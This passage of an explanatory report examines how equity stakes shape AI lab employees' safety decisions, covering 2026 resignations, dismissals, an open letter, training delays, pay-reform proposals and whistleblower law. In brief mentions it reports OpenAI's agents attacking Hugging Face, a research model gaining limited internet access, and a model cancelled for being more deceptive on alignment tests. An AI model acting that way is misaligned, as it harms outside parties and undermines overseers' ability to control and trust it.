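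Whether Mowshowitz is right depends a lot on whether the board still has to approve such a change. If it does, the founders and staff can't easily overrule the trust. If their votes are enough without the board, the trust keeps its power only as long as either the founders or the staff support it.

### Would staff vote for caution?

Some features of Class E should favour caution. The people with the most votes have promised to give away a large part of their wealth, and many apparently want to spend it on AI safety. If the ballot is secret, they can also vote without risking their jobs, which removes ordinary employees' biggest financial reason for keeping quiet.

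The employees with the most votes also have the most charitable money that depends on the share price. For an early employee on the three-to-one match, each pledged share brings one vote and sends four shares to charity. If the share price fell 2% from $83, the charity would lose $6.64 for each of those votes. Giving every employee one vote would shift influence toward recent hires, who have usually pledged less but have more unvested equity to lose.

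Loyalty could matter more than either. Early employees have worked with the founders for years and owe them much of their wealth. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei with as little explanation as OpenAI's board gave for dismissing Sam Altman, staff might well side with him. Instead of threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff had to, some of them might be able to vote to weaken the trust without risking their equity.

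The trust may not always be the more cautious side. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders can also choose caution, as when Dario Amodei announced the training delay of November 2026. If the trust's directors wanted to end such a delay and the founders wanted to keep it, a staff vote for the founders would be a vote for caution. It would be more worrying if staff helped the founders overrule the trust to allow a release, because people with billions of dollars at stake would have defeated the only body designed to have no financial stake.

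Staff will probably never vote on a particular model, since Class E covers only limited matters. Their vote is also temporary, because Class E ends when Class F does. Anthropic starts to wind up Class F once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, the company takes back the founders' share without payment, according to Libnanews. The trust will still choose most of the board if its own share remains in place. Class A shareholders will elect the other directors, and KSL reports that board members will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for investors to replace them quickly. Employees will then vote only through the Class A shares they haven't sold or given away.

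## Resignations, open letters and delayed models in 2026

Employees who thought in 2026 that AI companies were moving too fast could resign, speak out while keeping their jobs, or sign a letter with colleagues. Because resigning could cost millions of dollars and signing a letter almost nothing, these acts aren't equally good evidence of how equity affects people.

### Leaving before or after the shares vest

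Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. In a public post, he warned that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Within days the post had more than 115 million views.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no vested stock, because staff must stay for six months before any vests. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

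The size of his award isn't public. If it was $4 million over four years, $500,000 would have vested at six months, and he would have had to work until 2030 for the other $3.5 million. The $500,000 is the better measure of what his timing cost him, because he could have received it by keeping quiet for two more months. If the award was in RSUs, which also depended on a listing, he would have had to wait about ten weeks, until 19 November. He also left the industry, so no rival would replace the money.

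But Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two years. Its value isn't public either, but someone with vested OpenAI equity can probably give up an Anthropic award more easily than a new graduate can. His statement about having nothing to gain covers only Anthropic. In principle, alarm about Anthropic could help a competitor's shareholders, but Coxon criticised both companies and suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary, according to Mint. A pause would be unlikely to help the value of his OpenAI stake.

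He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was afraid that it would "cut corners" later, under pressure to race. His case therefore shows that someone will give up unvested equity over a general worry about where the industry is going, but not whether an employee with millions at stake would reveal a particular failure that the company wanted to hide.

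David Robinson probably had much less to forfeit when he left OpenAI at about the start of October. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had been there for three and a half years, led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. On an ordinary four-year schedule, seven-eighths of his first grant would have vested. OpenAI was worth about $28 billion when he joined, so equity granted then would have been worth about 18 times as much at its 2025 valuation, before dilution.

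Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he wanted AI companies to be more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" to catch human errors. In the long extracts in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he blames overconfidence and haste, not pay. He came closer to discussing money when he argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

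Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems. His essay *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) blames competition for too little investment in safety and doesn't discuss his own shares. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* also reports that Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind. Leaving Google is financially simpler because Alphabet is already publicly traded.

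Two people had already left for other reasons in February. Tech Brew (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee named Sharma felt constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She thought the company's new "economic engine" would weaken its promises to users, a concern about revenue rather than employees' shares.

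### Speaking out and staying

The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

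Hubinger said this about ten weeks before his employer's listing, when a scare could have cost everyone who worked there money. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. That is a good reason to think Hubinger means what he said, but it doesn't show whether equity affects what he asks Anthropic to do about the risk.

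Hubinger's estimate was also consistent with Anthropic's public statements. Dario Amodei had long agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hubinger would have tested the company's tolerance much more by calling for it to cancel a particular model.

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same estimate of more than 10%. Another OpenAI safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, wrote of being "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects their posts and the company's statements.

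OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. In a later statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The researchers replied that they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated with directors and senior executives when talking to outsiders. They also worried that how OpenAI announced the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

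Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI says there was a further breach of trust but hasn't said what it was. The forfeiture channel, however, depends on what the remaining staff believe. Suppose about 60 people at OpenAI were as outspoken as these three. A colleague who thought OpenAI had dismissed the three for their views would put the risk of speaking out at 5%, the figure used in the earlier calculations. A colleague who believed the company's account would see little risk in criticising it, but good reason to be careful with documents.

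### Bengio's advice to leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, thinks safety-minded staff should leave the companies building frontier models. In an essay published by Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) accepted that people inside the companies have more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work wasn't slowing the AI race enough.

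In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, CBS News asked Bengio about Anthropic's newly rich staff. He answered that researchers should look honestly at their work and ask whether it fits their values, but he didn't say how much weight they should give to the money. The average Anthropic employee who left on this advice would have forfeited equity worth about $26 million at the offer price six weeks later.

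In his essay, Bengio discusses the profit motive mostly as a constraint on chief executives, and he contrasts them with LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, which has no shareholders. He is recruiting for LawZero, so he has an interest in persuading people to move, though not as a shareholder.

By his own account, he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. He calls this motivated reasoning and doesn't attribute it to shares. His account supports the view of the Anthropic employee who expected friends and a good job to bias them more than equity would. If that is right, a researcher who gave away every share could still find reasons to continue the work.

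### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the main AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, rather than for a pause.

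*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, gives the signers' employers. The last column is rough because it uses Anthropic's September headcount and a 2025 figure for OpenAI.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers | Share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | About 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | About 8% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Not comparable, as most staff don't work on AI |
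| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not comparable |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not comparable |

Wang later guessed that the signers, who by then numbered 1,386, made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the frontier labs.

People with large financial stakes in these companies signed, including Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, who each had a stake worth about $20 billion at the later offer price. Joshua Achiam signed about two months after testifying that his OpenAI stake was worth more than $10 million. Carlsmith, who had worried that Anthropic equity would make him less willing to push for things that hurt the company, also signed. So did Coxon, Hubinger, Wang and all three of the people who had left Google.

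These names are only weak evidence against the idea that large stakes simply make people oppose any talk of slowing down, because signing put few jobs at risk. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim, as Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* shows, and Altman said the company had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or to keep their politics private.

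### Why an industry-wide slowdown costs less

The signers acknowledged that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped.

Suppose there are two AI companies. One that slows down alone loses 20% of its value as customers leave, and the other gains 15%. If both slow down, their revenue arrives later and each loses 5%. Each company that races also adds to the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry, which costs both companies another 5% on average. The change in one company's value is then:

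| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| This company races | −10% | +10% |
| This company slows down | −25% | −5% |

An employee with a $15 million stake loses $1.5 million if both companies race, $750,000 if both slow down, and $3.75 million if only their own employer slows down. An employee who cared only about the value of their shares would therefore have reason to ask the government to slow every company down, but to oppose a slowdown at their own company alone.

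These numbers are invented. An employee who sees no danger of an accident would lose 5% from a joint slowdown instead of gaining, but that is still only a quarter of the loss from slowing down alone. One signature also has a tiny effect. If the letter had a 1% chance of leading to a joint slowdown that cost this employee $750,000, the expected loss from the whole letter would be $7,500, or about $7 for each of the 1,134 signatures.

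A signature therefore doesn't show whether an employee would accept a large loss for safety. Critics made a similar point at the time. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints that the signers were virtue signalling, and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Another was regulatory capture, meaning that the companies wanted rules that would suit them. If a slowdown also kept new competitors out, shareholders at the leading companies might gain overall.

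A law that can stop a particular company is a harder test, because it could be used against the signers' own employer. In July 2026, Amodei signed on to pacing the whole industry. But that autumn Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would have made it extremely hard for the government to stop a dangerous model, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The government would have had to prove an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and any order to stop would have expired after 45 days. Amodei has since called for stronger powers to block training.

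### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in the late summer. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* says the company was strengthening its safeguards. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company gives those dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

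During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model its researchers had raised concerns about. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, reportedly said it had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, which must have reduced the commercial cost.

Researchers objected to a model at their company shortly before its planned release, and the company cancelled it. This is the best evidence from 2026 that employees with large equity stakes can stop a product. Wiblin argues that such objections work partly because AI companies fear losing the staff they need. That fear gives employees leverage over management, even when they hold equity.

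The cost to the researchers is hard to work out because OpenAI's shares have no daily price. A deceptive model could have embarrassed OpenAI as well as harmed outsiders, so this was not the hardest kind of case.

### Anthropic before the listing

Critics had long doubted that Anthropic would slow down at its own expense. When the company proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

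In early September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were "a good first step" but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

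### The delay of 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety work wasn't satisfactory by then. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that protect its models from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research the next one.

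The shares closed at $91.88 on the Friday before the announcement and at $106.45 that Monday. At that price they were still about 5% below their first trade. (CNN's report, which Scripps News carried, says the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion, but those two figures seem to use different share counts.)

On paper, the $14.57 rise was worth about $3.5 billion to each founder and $7.7 million to the average employee. But AI shares in general were recovering that day from a sell-off that had put the S&P 500 index into a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. To remove the market's effect, economists calculate

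unexplained rise = r − β × m

where r is the rise in the company's shares, m is the rise in comparable shares, and β measures how strongly the company's shares usually move with the others. Suppose that AI shares rose by 4% and that Anthropic's usually move twice as much. Eight points of the 15.9% would then be due to the market, leaving 7.9% for the delay and all the other news that day. If AI shares rose by 6% and β was 2.5, less than 1% would be left. Researchers normally estimate β from months of prices, and Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement.

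Whatever caused the rise, the people who made the decision didn't suffer an immediate loss.

The timing could support a less flattering interpretation. If news of a delay had cut the offer price by 2%, Anthropic would have raised about $1.6 billion less than the $81 billion it did, whereas after the listing new shareholders would share any loss. But the founders had sold only about 1.4% of their holdings and couldn't sell most of the rest for months, so they would have borne nearly all of any lasting fall in the value of their shares.

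### Six weeks or three days

WPXI reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One reason may be that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods.

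A six-week delay could be a real commercial risk for Anthropic's shareholders and still barely change when the world gets dangerous AI. If the company was three months ahead of a rival, the delay could use up nearly half of that lead, while the public would gain a few days plus any benefit from the security work.

If the delay sets Anthropic back by no more than three days, shareholders lose very little. At a discount rate of 10% a year, receiving all the company's future profits three days late would reduce its value by about 0.08%, or $12,000 for someone with a $15 million stake. A six-week setback would cost the same person about $170,000. Neither figure includes revenue lost from customers who switch to a rival, and the pause in releases may matter more to those customers than the training delay.

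The decision is therefore decent evidence that a company whose leaders have $20 billion stakes will accept some commercial risk for safety. It gives little evidence of whether they would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead.

### The people who said nothing

This account includes only people whose actions left a record. It omits any employee who saw a problem but kept quiet because of their unvested shares. Researchers call this a selection problem because the cases they can see differ systematically from the ones they can't.

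Let w be the number of employees worried enough to speak out if money were no object, and s the fraction of them whom equity keeps quiet. The number who speak is

w × (1 − s)

If 20 people at a company speak out, they may be all of its worried employees, or there may be 200 worried employees, 180 of whom stayed quiet because of their equity. Counting resignations and letters can't distinguish these cases, and more dissent doesn't prove that equity now keeps a smaller share of worried employees quiet. The number of worried employees probably rose at every AI company after the Hugging Face attack, so the number of critics could have grown even if equity had kept a larger share of worried employees quiet.

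The people who speak out are also unrepresentative of those who don't. Coxon had vested nothing at Anthropic and had equity elsewhere. Robinson had probably vested most of his first grant. Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his family's wealth in 2024, was plainly unusual. An employee with four years of savings in one company, $5 million in unvested equity and a mortgage may be much more typical, and is less likely to give an interview.

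In remarks to Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon said his former colleagues stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", rather than because of their shares. People accepted that the race was happening, he said, and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Benton similarly describes researchers who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

Both men know these workplaces, and competition may well explain more of the silence than equity does. But somebody with $26 million to lose would also find it comfortable to believe that leaving would change nothing. Mayraz's farmers expected high wheat prices when they stood to profit from them. An employee could come to believe in the same way that the race is unstoppable, and would then sincerely give the race, rather than the money, as their reason for staying.

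The evidence on model decisions has the same gap. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra made news, but if an evaluator at some company approved a borderline model, that release looked like any other.

The companies themselves could find some of the missing cases. They know when each employee's equity vests and, if they keep proper records, when that person raises a concern. A six-month cliff like Anthropic's is especially useful because employees know little more about the company the week after it than the week before, but the money they would lose if dismissed drops suddenly. If objections jump just after the cliff, some people had been waiting for their shares. The comparison would still miss employees who had talked themselves out of the concern.

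## Proposals to separate safety judgments from share value

### Cash for the people who judge risk

The simplest proposal, from Adam Scholl's 2024 essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, is for AI companies to pay cash to the people who assess a model's risks, so that delaying a release would no longer lower the value of their pay.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would keep new pay from adding to their financial incentive to protect the share price. For most employees that incentive was already weak ($3,000 in the earlier example). But a stake can also bias what its owner believes, as the wheat-price experiment suggests, and this can happen just as easily to someone with no influence over the company's decisions as to someone with a lot. More accurate judgments are therefore a better argument for cash than braver evaluators.

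Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares reduces the pressure created by the risk of forfeiture only if the company pays the cash as they earn it. A $4 million cash bonus that vests over four years is as easy to lose as $4 million in shares on the same schedule.

Some readers of the essay thought the idea too expensive. One estimated that replacing equity with cash for a thousand mid-level staff would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. If OpenAI had 100 evaluators and paid each of them in cash the $1.5 million that its average employee received in stock in 2025, it would need $150 million a year, about 2.5% of what it spent on stock pay. It could raise much of that by selling investors the shares it no longer gave to evaluators.

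The shares evaluators already hold are a bigger problem than their future pay, because changing future pay wouldn't affect them. The average Anthropic employee had about $26 million in unvested shares at the listing. The company could replace those awards with fixed sums based on the current share price, but this would cost $2.6 billion for 100 people with average awards, and anyone who expected the price to rise would probably refuse.

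A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, because the engineer who builds a test, the manager who summarises the results and the executive who reads the summary all affect the outcome. A narrow definition would leave out some of these people, and a broad one would bring back the expense. One reader replied that a company ought to know who is responsible for these judgments anyway.

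Cash could also discourage people from moving into evaluation. Suppose a researcher moved in April 2026 and took $1 million in cash instead of Anthropic shares at the tender price of $25.91. At the offer price in November, the shares would have been worth $3.2 million. After a few such cases, a company might struggle to get its best researchers to take the job. But if paying in shares attracts optimists, paying in cash might attract people with more doubts about the company, and such doubts can be useful in a safety evaluator.

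Another reader worried that colleagues would stop treating evaluators as part of the team, and so take their warnings less seriously. The reply was that a company should act on an estimate of risk whether or not the person who made it seems loyal. The reader agreed, but doubted that AI companies work that well in practice, and still favoured paying evaluators in cash.

Paying safety evaluators only in cash would make their reports more trustworthy, but the leaders who receive those reports would still hold shares. A founder with $20 billion in stock would have just as much reason to ignore a warning. No leading AI company is known to pay its evaluators this way.

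### Capping the gains, or selling early

A cap limits how much a share can pay its holder. An employee might hold 10,000 shares granted at $25.91, with a cap of three times that price, or $77.73. If the shares trade at $83, the holder could support a short delay that lowered the price by 2% without losing money, because the price would still be above the cap. A serious accident that lowered the price by 30% would still cost the holder $196,300.

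The cap works only while it is slightly below the share price. If the price rose to $240, even an accident that halved it would cost the holder nothing. If the cap is far above the price, it has no effect. For equity granted at a valuation of $28 billion, a cap of 100 times the grant value, like OpenAI's old one, would take effect only at a valuation of about $2.8 trillion, before dilution.

A cap also makes staff easy to poach once they reach it, since a rival can offer shares that can still rise in value. The employer could respond with new capped grants, but these would expose employees to the share price again. A cap also does not help employees who fear losing unvested shares.

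Selling shares early is easier to arrange. If the employee in the earlier example sold $8 million of their $10 million in vested shares and bought a broad index fund, a 2% fall in the company's shares would cost them about $140,000 instead of $300,000. They would still forfeit $5 million if they lost their job, but they would have savings outside the company to live on.

A company could give evaluators priority in tender offers and exempt them from most of the lock-up. Investors might take the sales as a bad sign, though announcing preset selling plans in advance would reduce that risk. A more serious objection is that people who have sold their shares also have less to lose from an accident. Concern for their reputation should offset some of this, because approving a model that then causes a disaster could end an evaluator's career. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let staff sell shares, but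 neither is known to give evaluators special terms.

### Keeping shares after a safety dispute

The risk of forfeiting unvested equity needs a different remedy. A company could promise that equity will keep vesting for, say, two years after an employee resigns in good faith over safety. Employers sometimes do this for people who retire or fall ill.

Letting employees who resign over safety keep their unvested equity could invite abuse. Anthropic employees have an average of $26 million unvested, so someone who already planned to leave would have a strong incentive to claim a safety concern. Twenty such departures a year could cost $520 million if each person kept all of their unvested equity. To prevent this, the company could require a specific written objection some months before the resignation, limit the amount, and have outsiders decide whether the objection was sincere. The outsiders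 shouldn't have to decide whether the objection was right, because then only employees certain of winning would risk resigning.

A cash payment fixed at the share price on the leaving date would be better than letting departing employees keep their shares, because shareholders lose wealth if their public criticism lowers the price. The promise should cover dismissal as well as resignation, or it would give the company's internal critics a financial incentive to resign. Dismissals are harder to judge, however. For example, a panel could test OpenAI's account of why it dismissed three safety researchers only if it saw the evidence.

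If the panel upheld four out of five genuine claims in full, the employee's expected loss from a 5% risk of dismissal would fall from $250,000 to $50,000. Cash pay or a cap would make a much smaller difference for the same person. No leading AI company is known to offer such a panel.

### Taking pay back after an accident

Shareholders can gain from a release that is bad for the world, because they don't bear all the harm. In *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann described the same problem in banks, where depositors and taxpayers bear some of the losses from a failed gamble. They proposed tying executives' pay to a mix of the bank's securities, including bonds as well as shares, so that executives would care about losses too big for shareholders to absorb.

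Bonds would help less at an AI company. Bondholders lose money when a company can't pay its debts, but they don't bear any further harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion risked an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage, far more than its shareholders and bondholders together could lose.

A clawback goes further by letting the company reclaim money it has already paid, or that executives made by selling their shares. In that example, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company was $100,000 better off with the release. If a clawback also took $20 million of their earlier share sales after the accident, which had a 1% chance of happening, their expected loss would rise by $200,000 and they would be better off waiting.

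Clawbacks give people who could lose their fortunes after an accident a strong reason to hide it or blame something else. They may also penalize people for a disaster that nobody could have predicted. A fairer version would apply to the executives who approve releases, exempt anyone who had objected in writing, and have outsiders decide each case. Nasdaq already requires listed companies, now including Anthropic, to reclaim some executive pay after accounting errors, but that rule doesn't cover safety failures.

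### Judges with no stake

Companies could also have people who own no shares make the safety judgments. Financial auditors are a precedent, since US rules bar them from owning stock in the companies they audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can choose most of the board but doesn't approve model releases.

Independent oversight inside the companies is rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic's role doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because in 2024 the company gave it to Jared Kaplan, a founder with a $20 billion stake.

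The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California legislators removed a similar measure, third-party auditing, from the state's AI safety law before the governor signed it, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports.

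An outside evaluator may hold no shares in the company it evaluates, but it still risks losing that company as a client. The auditors in the experiments tended to favour the company that had supposedly hired them. Licensing evaluators wouldn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed firm. A regulator could fix that by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

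Another weak point is that a company can suspend the accounts of outside testers who find something inconvenient, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out.

### The law in December 2026

Whistleblower law mainly addresses the risk that employees forfeit equity for raising safety concerns, by punishing employers that retaliate or making them pay damages. California's SB 53 is in force, while the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August 2026.

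| | Who is covered | What they may report | Can they recover lost unvested equity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only for breaches of the law | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | The law doesn't mention equity |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Unsettled |
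| EU directive | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Full compensation in principle, but national law decides the details |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold because nobody can calculate the harm from a new AI system that precisely. It also finds the definition of a covered employee unclear, since a court could read it as covering anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

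The law applies to developers that have used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. According to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed that level in January 2026, though the list has probably grown since.

Covered employees do get some strong protections. The statute, as published on FindLaw, bans contracts that stop them from reporting these dangers to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and generally tell directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

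A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, which could be the most valuable part of the law for someone with a lot of unvested equity. If the order keeps them in their job, their shares should normally continue vesting, and no one has to work out later what the shares would have been worth. Without an order, it is less clear what they could recover. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options aren't "wages", although employees can still seek damages for losing them.

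LawAI notes that California's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Both amounts are small for a company that pays its staff billions of dollars in stock.

The federal bill would cover more people and set a lower threshold for danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

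Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, successful claimants would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this would probably let people recover vested equity that a company had taken away, but courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity that had yet to vest. Suppose an employee with a $300,000 salary and $1.5 million of shares vesting each year is unlawfully dismissed and spends a year out of work. Double back pay is $600,000 if the court counts only salary and $3.6 million if it also counts the shares. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a few words naming equity. Some of them work for a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so they are advocates, but they are right that the law leaves this question open.

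Another gap in the federal bill is that a company could still ask staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement, even though it couldn't enforce the agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues explain that such agreements frighten people who don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC's rule against obstructing whistleblowers bans these agreements even if they silence no one, and in one case the penalty was $18 million. California's SB 53 has a similar ban for covered employees, so it is stronger than the federal bill on this point.

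Neither the California law nor the federal bill protects staff of independent testing organisations who report on an AI company they have no contract with. Neither clearly protects someone who goes straight to the public, so an employee who published a post like Jacob Coxon's while still in the job would take a large legal risk. The EU directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office also runs what Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. An engineer in San Francisco could send it a report, but may not be able to use European law against an American employer that dismissed them for it.

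California's protections may not last in their present form. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to one sponsor's office, the FRONTIER Act would bring state laws on frontier AI safety under federal control. If Congress passed the bill without strong whistleblower rules, some employees could have less protection than they do now.

### What the companies promise

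OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause in 2024 and promised not to cancel vested equity. Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October it added a broader promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. It promised that any non-disparagement clause it used would let people raise safety concerns publicly and reveal that the clause existed.

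These promises help people who have left with vested shares, but they don't cover the unvested equity that current employees would lose if dismissed. For the average Anthropic employee, the unvested equity is the larger amount. Companies can also change their policies. Stelling and colleagues found that some safety commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. A promise would be harder to break if a company put it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, because the company can be fined up to $1 million for breaching the framework.

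### Rewards compared with stakes

At the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, a $10 million penalty would earn a whistleblower $1 million to $3 million. Hill estimates that about 2,800 Anthropic employees have stakes worth more than $10 million.

Only the unvested part of a stake is at risk, however. For someone who cares only about money, reporting is worthwhile if

chance of a reward × reward > chance of losing the job × unvested equity

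Suppose an employee has $5 million in unvested equity and their chance of losing the job is as high as 82%, the retaliation rate among named whistleblowers in the fraud study. Their expected loss is $4.1 million. If they have a one-in-four chance of a reward, it must be at least $16.4 million to offset that loss. This requires a penalty of about $55 million if the whistleblower receives 30% of it, or $164 million if they receive 10%. A one-in-four chance may be too optimistic, since the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, though an engineer with internal documents has much better odds than the average tipster.

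Current AI laws offer nothing close to these sums. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill rewards whistleblowers, and even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be only $300,000. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for companies that retaliate against whistleblowers. If safety violations carried a similar fine, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $500 million. A whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of that, or $50 million to $150 million, which would be enough to compete with most employees' stakes.

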